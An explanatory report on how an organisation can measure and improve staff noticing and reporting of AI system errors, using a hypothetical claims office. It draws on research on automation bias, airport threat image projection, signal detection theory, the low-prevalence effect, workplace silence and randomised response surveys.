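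Long use may weaken the skills that checking requires. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to the "irony of automation", the 1983 idea that the more a system does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. They consider research on such effects to be at an early stage. If claims operators lost skill in the same way, their noticing rate could fall over several years even if the system, their workload and their willingness to report stayed the same.

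### Errors that staff caught, and errors that nobody saw

Operators do not always follow a faulty system. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which allegations of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

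The workers were doing their real jobs, which makes this better evidence about everyday work than a simulator study with student volunteers. They also had information from the call and the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone. But the study concerns one tool in one county, and some wrong scores still influenced decisions. A worker could also reject a wrong score because it did not fit the family, without realising that the software had a fault, so an office could have many correct overrides and still receive no report of the fault.

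Staff can see almost no sign of some faults. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes four failures in the alerts that a Boston hospital's records system showed its doctors. One alert, which reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working after the drug's internal code was changed in another system. The fault went undetected for years, until someone demonstrating the software saw that the alert did not appear. Another failure, after a software upgrade, produced many spurious alerts.

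Doctors can complain about an absurd alert when they see one, but when no alert appears, they can't tell from its absence whether the system failed or the patient didn't need one. Such faults seem to be common. In a survey by the same researchers, 93% of the chief medical information officers who replied had experienced at least one malfunction, though the sample was small and those who had seen a fault may have been more likely to reply.

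The claims office should therefore not rely on its operators to notice missing warnings. If the system normally flags possible underpayments in 2% of files, or about 200 a month, the office's technicians should receive an automatic notice when that number drops sharply. They can also run a few standard test files after every update to check that the expected warnings appear.

### From noticing an error to reporting it

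The experiments described here recorded mammogram ratings, diagnostic scores, aircraft identifications, corrected annotations and responses to simulated events. These outcomes can show whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they would report it to another person. Wright and colleagues come closest to addressing this because they looked at how hospitals discover faults, but they did not measure what share of the doctors who noticed a fault told anyone.

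These outcomes are imperfect even as measures of noticing. A doctor may suspect that a recommendation is wrong but follow it anyway, for lack of time or confidence, and the score records only the wrong diagnosis. A cadet who keeps a correct answer may not have examined the recommendation at all.

An experiment that records only corrections would score an operator who fixes a payment the same as one who fixes it and also alerts the board. Researchers could add a button for reporting problems and record its use separately from the participant's final decision, to measure how many people who caught an error also reported it.

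Without that measure, the board could miss an improvement in noticing, because the number of escalations might not change. Suppose training doubles the noticing rate in the troubled office from 0.25 to 0.5, so that operators notice 120 problems a year instead of 60. If they can fix the extra problems quickly and don't think them worth mentioning, they will still report only 12. The reporting rate will halve to 0.1, managers will forward 6 reports as before, and the board may conclude that the training failed, even though operators are catching twice as many errors and claimants may be much better off.

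Automation bias is well documented and can explain why problems go unnoticed, but a low count of reports can also mean that operators notice problems and don't report them. At the Dutch chemical plant, for example, operators would not have reported most of the errors they had noticed and corrected. Automation bias cannot explain why operators keep quiet about problems they recognise, which may be due to fear or a belief that reporting is futile.

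### Distrust can raise the count

People can also rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the system is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

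Operators who distrust an AI system can escalate more often even when it makes no more errors. Suppose a newspaper reports that another insurer's system cheated its customers, and operators in the troubled office start reporting 1 in every 2,000 of their own system's correct recommendations as errors. That adds about 60 mistaken reports a year. If managers forward half of them, the board will receive 36 reports instead of 6.

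The board can detect this by having someone check each report against the written criteria. The number of confirmed problems would still be 6, but the share of reports that proved correct would have fallen from 100% to 17%. Distrust could also make operators check more carefully and find real problems they used to miss, and then the number of confirmed problems would also rise. The board should track that number separately and not dismiss a wave of reports because many of them are wrong.

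Distrust may also reduce reporting. An operator who considers the system useless might decide every claim without looking at its recommendations. Such an operator would make many silent overrides, and might see no point in telling the board about another bad recommendation.

The prevalence of algorithm aversion is hard to estimate. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice. That gives roughly 520 trials with advice, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, although the paper describes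 a narrower selection. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. But they make the sensible broader point that a remedy can make people less likely to accept bad advice without making them better at accepting good advice, so an office should measure both.

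### Reducing automation bias

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the best direct test of a remedy with a current language model. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three other language models. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

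The benefit could therefore be substantial or close to nothing. The doctors received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The remedy also depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect a mistake that researchers inserted on purpose more easily than one that all the models share. If a green light appeared beside a wrong recommendation, operators might check that recommendation even less than they would without the light. An office that wants to use such signals should first count how often the light would have been green for its own past errors.

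The evidence on training is mixed. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of AI training did not prevent doctors from following bad advice, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped. The cadets did better than the public, but not necessarily because of their education. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the older experiments that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Practice with the system's actual mistakes seems more promising than general warnings, since Bengio and colleagues report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. In the mammogram study, 10 correct suggestions came before the first wrong one. A new claims operator's first week should include some of the system's known failures.

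Mosier and colleagues tested the common proposal of holding people accountable and found that imposing extra accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless did check more and make fewer errors, but this second result came from an analysis after the experiment and may only mean that conscientious pilots were also careful. Threatening to discipline operators for missed errors could do little to help them notice errors, while giving them a reason to hide those they discover late.

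*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found better results from designs that make people verify the output independently. In the claims office, the screen might show the relevant policy clause beside the claimant's evidence for the operator to compare, instead of a paragraph explaining the system's confidence. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating staff and adding pauses at important decisions. Research on attention supports both ideas, but less strongly than a trial with AI agents would.

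A second, broader search may help with omission errors. When Shin gave 24 cases to an independent AI reviewer with an open-ended instruction, the reviewer recovered every finding the first model had left out. However, the sample was small and the cases were invented, and a reviewer that raises too many trivial points would cause alarm fatigue, as any noisy system does. The claims office could test this approach on a few hundred old files whose problems it already knows.

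Operators could also decide before they see the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its answer before forming their own. The cadets and the public both answered first, and most resisted wrong advice, but their task was too different from the medical ones to show that answering first was the reason.

The claims office could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random 5% of files, or 6,000 a year, until the operator has entered a decision. In the troubled office, about 12 of those files would contain a reportable problem, and operators would normally correct about 2 of these before payment. If they reached the right decision in 9 of the 12 without seeing the recommendation, the board would have strong evidence that seeing it first was causing them to miss errors. Reviewers would need to examine every file in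 which the operator and the system disagreed, because the operator will sometimes be wrong. If deciding unaided took ten minutes longer per file, the test would take 1,000 hours of operators' time, plus the reviewers' work.

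## Testing operators with planted errors

A random audit can show how many problems never reached the board, but it rarely shows where they were lost. A planted error can show where, because the office knows in advance where the mistake is. The office can then track the error and measure separately how often operators notice such errors, how often they report them, and how often the reports are forwarded.

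### Threat images at airports

Airport security has used this method the longest. Threat image projection (TIP) adds prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the false image disappears and the screener must examine the bag again, in case it also contains a real threat. The system records each test as a hit or a miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

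Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Researchers commonly want a reliability of at least 0.7, which took about 100 tests per screener. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score has consequences for the screener, would have taken between 357 and 728 tests, depending on the half-year.

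They also compared TIP scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images. TIP scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

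TIP results can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which hit rates dropped by 2% after ten minutes of busy screening and then fell faster and faster.

Threat Image Projection (TIP) measures only whether airport screeners notice a planted threat. A screener who presses the button both records the suspicion and stops the bag, but a claims operator can correct a file without telling anyone. The claims office therefore has to check whether operators report each planted error as well as whether they notice it.

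### Planting errors in claims files

The best source of realistic errors is the AI system's past mistakes. The claims office can take closed files in which reviewers have confirmed a reportable problem, change the names and dates, and return them to the queue with the original wrong recommendation. Some airports use a similar version of TIP that shows prerecorded images of complete bags, so staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand. The office should include omissions, such as a letter the system never mentioned, as well as wrong payments. The collection will still contain too few of the errors that are hardest to spot, because the office can reuse only errors that someone has found.

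The office should spread the tests out. If it plants 200 errors over a year, operators will see one about every 600 decisions. If it planted all 200 in one month, serious errors would be about eleven times as common as usual, and operators would probably become more alert.

Planting an error in a reused file is safer than inserting a wrong recommendation into a live claim, because no claimant is waiting for money. The payment software must still block any payment or letter on that file. One person outside the claims teams should keep the list of planted errors, make sure that no report of a planted error leads the board to suspend the system or notify a regulator, and remove these reports from the escalation count.

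For each planted error, the office records four things:

- when the operator opened the file
- whether the operator changed or questioned the recommendation
- whether and when the operator reported it
- whether and when the report reached the board

Each file should stay open for about 30 days, because operators notice some problems only after making a decision. Team leaders must not know which files are tests, since the office is also measuring whether they forward reports.

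The log won't show which operators saw the error and approved the file anyway. To find out, the office can ask operators about a few recent files, some of them ordinary, before revealing which one was a test. It should then show the operators the error and explain what they could have spotted. The airport in the Buser study discussed its covert tests with the screeners afterwards.

Suppose the claims office plants 200 errors and gets these results:

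| Step | Errors | Share of the step before | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | | |
| Noticed | 50 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| Reported | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Forwarded | 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

These are the troubled office's rates. The intervals widen at each step because fewer errors remain. The forwarding rate is based on only 10 reports, so the board can conclude little more than that managers probably stop some of them. If questioning operators, which takes 10 minutes, revealed another 10 who had noticed an error and let it through, the noticing rate would rise to 30% and the reporting rate would fall to 17%.

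Overall, 5 of the 200 errors reached the board, a capture rate of 2.5%, with an interval of about 1% to 6%. If real problems reach the board at the same rate, the 6 real escalations it received imply about 240 problems a year. Given the uncertainty in the test alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 560.

A board that only wants to know whether it has the healthy office or the troubled one could plant far fewer errors. If it planted 20, the healthy office would forward about 15 and the troubled one would usually forward one or none.

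Neither test could assess individual operators. With 200 planted errors and 300 operators, most operators would receive one or none in a year. Giving each operator the 100 tests that Buser and colleagues found necessary would take 30,000 planted errors, equal to a quarter of the office's annual decisions.

### Can operators not see the errors, or do they let them pass?

A noticing rate of 25% has two possible explanations. Operators may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may have doubts but question a recommendation only when they are nearly certain it is wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these explanations. It requires both the hit rate (here, the noticing rate) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct recommendations that operators question).

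TIP data often cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. At the airport in the Buser study, for example, the system counted all rejected bags together, including those rejected for containing too much liquid. The claims office can calculate the rate from its random audit. If reviewers confirm that the system was right in about 1,500 files and operators had questioned 15 of those recommendations, the false-alarm rate is 1%.

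The theory combines the two rates in two formulas:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 50% it is 0, for 25% it is −0.67 and for 1% it is −2.33. The claims office has a d′ of −0.67 + 2.33, or about 1.65. Its c is half the sum of 0.67 and 2.33, or about 1.5.

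Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well operators tell wrong recommendations from right ones. It would be 0 if they questioned both equally often, so 1.65 means they have a useful but imperfect ability to spot errors. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they question a recommendation. It would be 0 if they leaned neither way. Positive values mean they lean towards accepting recommendations, and 1.5 is a strong lean.

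Another office could have the same 25% hit rate because its operators were close to guessing. If they also questioned 20% of correct recommendations, d′ would be only about 0.17. Urging them to speak up would mostly produce more false alarms. They would first need help recognising errors, such as more time or better training.

The claims office's operators can already spot more errors than they act on, so the remedy is to make questioning a recommendation easier. Managers could shorten the rejection form, tell operators how often the system is wrong and stop criticising them for false alarms. But with the same sensitivity, operators who caught half of the errors would also question about 5% of correct recommendations, or 5,900 a year instead of 1,200. That is nearly 80 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. If each takes ten minutes, the office would spend 13 hours per extra error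 caught, which may be worthwhile for a wrongly refused claim but not for a small overpayment.

Better sensitivity avoids this trade-off. If d′ rose to 2.5 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, operators would notice about 57% of errors. The office would probably try both remedies.

These figures depend on the theory's assumption that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations follows two normal curves of equal width. They are also sensitive to small errors in a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, d′ would be 1.9.

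Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using this theory to study how people oversee AI. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the tendency to report an error. They also extend the theory to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. If the claims system refused more claims from one district than another, the office would have to decide whether fairness required equal refusal rates or equal treatment of similar claims before it could score an operator's objection as a hit or a false alarm.

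The theory also works for tasks closer to claims handling than to airport screening. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it in two online experiments on how the design of information affects people's ability to check what an AI system has extracted.

The claims office's d′ and c should be calculated from what operators noticed, not what they reported. Only 10 of the 200 planted errors led to a report, so a calculation based on reports would use a hit rate of 5%. Operators who corrected an error without telling anyone would then seem to have needed more evidence, even though they had already recognised the problem.

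### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiments on it, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

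People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that no target was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

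*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects and deciding sooner that nothing is there.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Rewards can help people detect rare targets, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had the stronger influence.

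Planting errors more often than they naturally occur therefore tends to overstate how often operators normally notice them. Suppose frequent tests lowered the operators' criterion from 1.5 to 1.0 while their sensitivity stayed at 1.65. They would notice about 43% of the planted errors, and the board would conclude that they normally noticed about 103 of the 240 real problems a year. Before the tests began, they had noticed only 60 a year.

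Planted targets can change how well people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, participants improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the tests. If the claims office planted only miscalculated payments, operators might get better at spotting those but not at spotting a missing letter.

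Planting even 200 errors a year would raise the frequency of serious errors in the office from 0.2% to about 0.37%. The resulting bias is probably small, but this is uncertain because most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. Announcing the test could also matter. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit comes from how common people believe targets are, so operators may check more carefully once they hear about the programme, however few errors the office plants.

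If the office planted errors permanently, the extra alertness would be a benefit as well as a source of bias. Airports use TIP partly to keep screeners alert. But planting errors may not be the best way to catch more real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Objections to planted errors

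Planted errors deceive operators about some of the files they handle. Airports limit the deception by telling screeners that some bags are tests but not which ones, and the claims office could do the same for operators and team leaders. A secret test might measure normal behaviour more accurately, but staff who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the next one. It seems better to announce the programme, wait a few months for its novelty to fade and accept that some bias may remain.

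Operators may also resent the extra work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for a large number of student answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about learning the system's strengths and weaknesses and using that knowledge to look for errors. Showing operators one of the system's real mistakes in a debriefing could teach them some of this, which is another reason to reuse past errors.

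Punishing people for missed tests would do more damage to trust. Some airports penalise screeners for low scores, but they have hundreds of results per person. The claims office would have at most one result per operator, so it should use the results only to judge the office as a whole and delete operators' names after the debriefing.

Frequent tests could also lead operators to dismiss a real fault as another test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related danger at airports, where screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the screen shows that no test image is present. The claims office can reduce this risk by testing rarely and requiring operators to report every suspected problem in the same way.

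Finally, operators may recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene. Examples included a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe and a gun placed where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

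Such flaws may matter less than their number suggests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on the same images. Threats that were badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimated that without the alignment flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. But that estimate does not cover implausible scenes, and the gap between TIP scores and covert tests in the Buser study suggests projected threats are easier to find overall.

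Operators could also recognise a planted file from an old form, a policy number in the wrong format or a claimant who never answers the phone. Before the programme starts, the office could show a few experienced operators a mix of planted and ordinary files and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the office should fix whatever gave the planted files away. It should also use each error only once, since operators will tell each other about the ones they find.

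## Finding out whether operators keep silent about what they notice

In the invented test with planted errors, operators noticed 50 errors and reported 10. The test cannot show why they did not report the other 40, and the office needs to know that before it chooses a remedy. A shorter form will not help an operator who fears being disciplined, and a promise of protection will not help one who thinks the error is too small to mention.

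### Why people keep quiet

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies covering 3,782 nurses. Many nurses feared discipline, legal action or blame from colleagues. Others did not know what to report or how. In an Ethiopian study, 43% did not know where to find the reporting form or how to submit it.

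Nurses' general attitudes to reporting do not reliably predict whether they report. In one study in the review, 84% of nurses said they would not hide an error out of self-interest. In another, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it.

Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues (2023) asked 308 nurses in Jordan whether they agreed with 19 possible reasons for not reporting incidents (*Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*). The table gives one example of each main kind of reason, with a remedy the claims office could try.

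| Reason | What nurses agreed with | Share | Possible remedy in the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | They worry about disciplinary action | 60% | No discipline for honest mistakes |
| Effort | They forget to report when the ward is busy | 54% | A report button in the claims software |
| Doubt whether it counts | The incident was too trivial | 51% | Written criteria with examples |
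| Belief that nothing will follow | Reporting is unlikely to improve care | 51% | Tell operators what changed after each report |
| Loyalty | Reporting someone else's mistake is not their job | 49% | Ask about the system's error, not about who approved it |

The order of these reasons means little. Between 44% and 60% of the nurses agreed with each of the 19 statements, so some may have agreed with whatever they read.

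More informatively, Oweidat and colleagues also asked nurses how often they reported each kind of incident and how often they thought they should. For a drug error caught before it reached the patient, 22% said they always reported it and 52% thought they always should. Nearly half therefore did not think these near misses always need a report, and clearer criteria might change their minds. But many nurses reported less often than they thought they should, and a clearer rule would do little to change that.

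People who use AI at work give similar reasons, at least in surveys sponsored by software companies. GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,500 employees and IT leaders. Among the employees, 83% worried that they could be blamed or fired for an AI mistake, and 31% felt an unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its errors. Also, 14% said they had reported an AI error to a manager or leader, who told them to stay quiet.

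Managers may not realise that their staff feel unsafe reporting problems with AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in the UK by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. The claims board should not rely on team leaders to tell it whether operators feel free to report.

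Silence can also become a habit of a whole organisation. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways for staff to give feedback. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. A new operator can then learn to keep quiet without ever being punished. If the theory is right, training individual operators to speak up will achieve little unless their managers change too.

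### Comparing what happened to workers with what they reported

Injury researchers measure silence by comparing two sources, one of which does not depend on workers reporting to their employer. *Accident under-reporting and safety climate*, from Tahira Probst's research group at Washington State University, distinguishes employees who do not tell their employer about an injury from employers who do not pass on the injuries they know about.

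Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) measured employers' underreporting of injuries at a large construction project by comparing companies' official injury logs with insurance records. Companies with a poor safety climate, where workers thought safety had a low priority, left an average of 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a good safety climate. Probst's *Organizational safety climate* examined underreporting by employees, surveying 1,238 people in 33 organisations. How supervisors enforced safety rules was a more consistent predictor of how many accidents employees left unreported than the safety climate of the whole organisation. If the same is true of claims handling, the board should expect reporting to differ between teams in the same office.

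Exhaustion, as well as fear, can separate people who report from people who don't. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* compared injuries that 214 hospital employees described in a survey with the hospital's register. The two rates had a concordance of only 36%, and emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of under-reporting. Exhausted operators might keep quiet because reporting is one more task.

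The claims office can make a similar comparison by surveying operators about the problems they noticed and counting the reports they made. Operators can describe only the problems they noticed, so the survey can help estimate the reporting rate but not the noticing rate.

### Asking about a specific event

The office should ask operators about the last time they thought a recommendation was seriously wrong, because a question such as "Do you feel able to report problems?" invites a polite answer. It should ask when this happened, what the system had recommended, what they did about the file, and whom they told. Operators who told no one should explain why in their own words before they see a list of reasons, since the nurses' answers suggest that people readily agree with items on a list.

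The survey should go to every operator. In the troubled office, operators notice 60 problems a year, so at most 60 of the 300 operators will have one to describe from the past 12 months. A sample of 50 operators would include at most about 10 of those 60.

Some operators who withheld a report will also hide that in the survey, especially if they think their manager will read the answers. The office can estimate how much being identifiable affects the answers by giving a random half of the operators a survey with their names on it and the other half an anonymous one. Suppose both surveys ask whether they have withheld a report in the past three years, and 12% of the 150 named operators say yes, compared with 30% of the 150 anonymous ones. The difference of 18 percentage points, give or take about 9, would be clear evidence that operators are less candid when the office can identify them.

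Even the 30% may be too low, because some people do not believe promises of anonymity. In Jordan, 46% of the nurses agreed that the hospital would track them down even if they left out their details. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey, and the office should not publish results for small teams, where a few details could identify someone.

The same comparison works for the office's reporting channels. If the anonymous channel receives several reports about a fault that no one has reported by name, operators probably consider that fault risky to discuss. The subjects of the anonymous reports are more useful than their number, since some people will choose the anonymous channel only because it is quicker. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate unless the channel lets the board send questions back to the reporter.

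People in exit interviews no longer depend on their manager, but they may still have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A claims operator is unlikely to have that much at stake but may need a reference. Someone outside the office should therefore conduct the interview, preferably a few months after the operator has left and with no effect on references or final pay.

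Operators who leave also differ from those who stay. Some leave because of the problems they saw, and others have grievances that affect what they remember. If 30 operators leave the claims office in a year, interviews with them may reveal a particular fault or a manager who discourages reports, but cannot show how often the operators who stayed withhold reports.

### Randomised response

Randomised response lets people admit to something without revealing it to the person who asks. Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965. In a later version, each operator rolls a die in private and then answers one question: "In the past three years, have you noticed a problem that the rule required you to report, but not reported it to anyone?"

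- On a 1, the operator answers "yes", whatever the truth.
- On a 6, the operator answers "no", whatever the truth.
- On a 2, 3, 4 or 5, the operator answers truthfully.

Nobody who sees a "yes" can know whether it came from the operator or from the die. But the die's effect on the total is predictable:

**share answering yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × share who have withheld a report**

Suppose 120 of the 300 operators, or 40%, answer "yes". About 50 of them will have rolled a 1. The other 70 come from the roughly 200 operators who answered truthfully, so about 35% of all operators, or 105 people, would have withheld a report.

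The 95% margin of error is

**1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 300) ÷ (4/6)**

or about 8 percentage points, which gives a range of 27% to 43%. The calculation treats the 300 operators as a sample of all the people who might do this job. For these 300 people alone, chance enters only through the die, and the margin is about 6 points.

In the healthy office, operators would withhold only about one report in three years. Nearly every "yes" would come from the die, so the estimate would be close to zero. It could be slightly negative if few operators rolled a 1.

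The 35% is a share of operators, not of problems, but the board can use it to calculate an upper limit on the reporting rate. If each of the 105 operators withheld at least one problem, and no two withheld the same one, they withheld at least 105 problems in three years. Operators in the troubled office report 12 problems a year, or 36 in three years, so they reported at most about 26% of the problems they noticed (36 of 141). The true rate is 20%, because some operators withheld more than one problem.

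The method works only if operators follow the die. A cautious operator may refuse to say "yes" after rolling a 1, or when the roll calls for a truthful answer and that answer is "yes". If a fifth of operators always said "no", the share answering "yes" would fall from 40% to 32%, and the estimate would fall from 35% to 23%. The instructions should include a practice round with a harmless question, and operators should use a physical die, because they may suspect that software records the roll.

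The protection is also only partial. If 35% of operators have withheld a report, someone who answers "yes" has a 73% chance of having withheld one, compared with 10% for someone who answers "no". An operator who understands this has some reason to be careful, so the office should not collect names with the answers.

The added privacy also makes the estimate less precise. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Randomised response needs more than twice as many people to match that, and in a team of 10 its margin would be about 46 points, which is too wide to be useful. The answers also don't show what the problem was or why the operator kept quiet, so the office would still need the detailed questions. Randomised response is most useful for checking whether an ordinary anonymous survey misses many of the operators who withheld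 a report. If 30% admit to withholding one in the anonymous survey and the randomised response estimate is 35%, the difference is within the margin of error, and the simpler method is probably good enough.

### Bonuses, penalties and targets

A bonus for having no incidents rewards people for not reporting problems as well as for preventing them. Suppose each member of a ten-person claims team receives €100 for every month without an escalation. An operator who escalates a problem then costs the team €1,000, including €900 that would have gone to colleagues. Loyalty to colleagues already discourages some people from reporting problems, and the bonus strengthens that effect.

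Punishment may also discourage reporting. Occupational Health & Safety's *When Good Safety Numbers Hide Great Risks* describes a peer-reviewed survey of union carpenters' apprentices by Lipscomb and colleagues (2013), in which injury reporting was 50% less common when employers disciplined workers over injuries. These employers may differ from others in many ways, so the discipline might not account for the whole difference. The US federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and a procedure that would deter a reasonable employee from reporting does not qualify. OSHA also advises employers to design incentive programmes that do not discourage reports.

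Direct evidence on bonuses is weaker. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, studied the industrial employees of whom fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness. They advised employers to design safety incentives carefully, to make work safer and discourage under-reporting. But they acknowledged that establishing the role of incentives more clearly would require comparing similar workplaces, or figures from before and after a scheme began, and their study did neither. Injury-free bonuses plausibly suppress reports, but these studies do not show by how much.

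An office that already pays such a bonus can compare escalations with the corrections in the software log. If escalations fell after the bonus started but the number of corrections of €1,000 or more stayed the same, operators are probably catching the same errors and reporting fewer of them.

Targets for a high number of reports cause the opposite problem. If every operator had to report one problem a quarter, the board would receive up to 1,200 reports a year. Operators in the troubled office notice only 60 reportable problems a year, so at least 95% of the reports would concern something else. Some operators might blame the system for their own mistakes. In GoTo's survey, 17% of employees admitted blaming AI for a mistake they had made at work.

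Protecting people who report seems more promising than paying them for each report. Smit and Peddle cite research in which a "just culture", where hospitals encourage staff to speak up about safety and do not blame them for it, increased the number of patient safety reports. Making reporting easier may also help. Occupational Health & Safety describes a manufacturing facility with web-based near-miss reporting that had a 78% lower accident rate than one that used paper. But the facilities may have differed in other ways, and the recorded accident rate itself depends on what people report.

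If the claims office wants a target, it should set one for the people who receive reports. Occupational Health & Safety suggests acknowledging each report within 24 to 48 hours and tracking how many problems the organisation fixes and verifies. Managers can meet these targets without discouraging anyone from reporting, and operators who hear what changed have less reason to think reporting is futile. Managers might still reject difficult reports to improve their figures, so the board should read a sample of closed reports.

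### Internal concerns at AI developers

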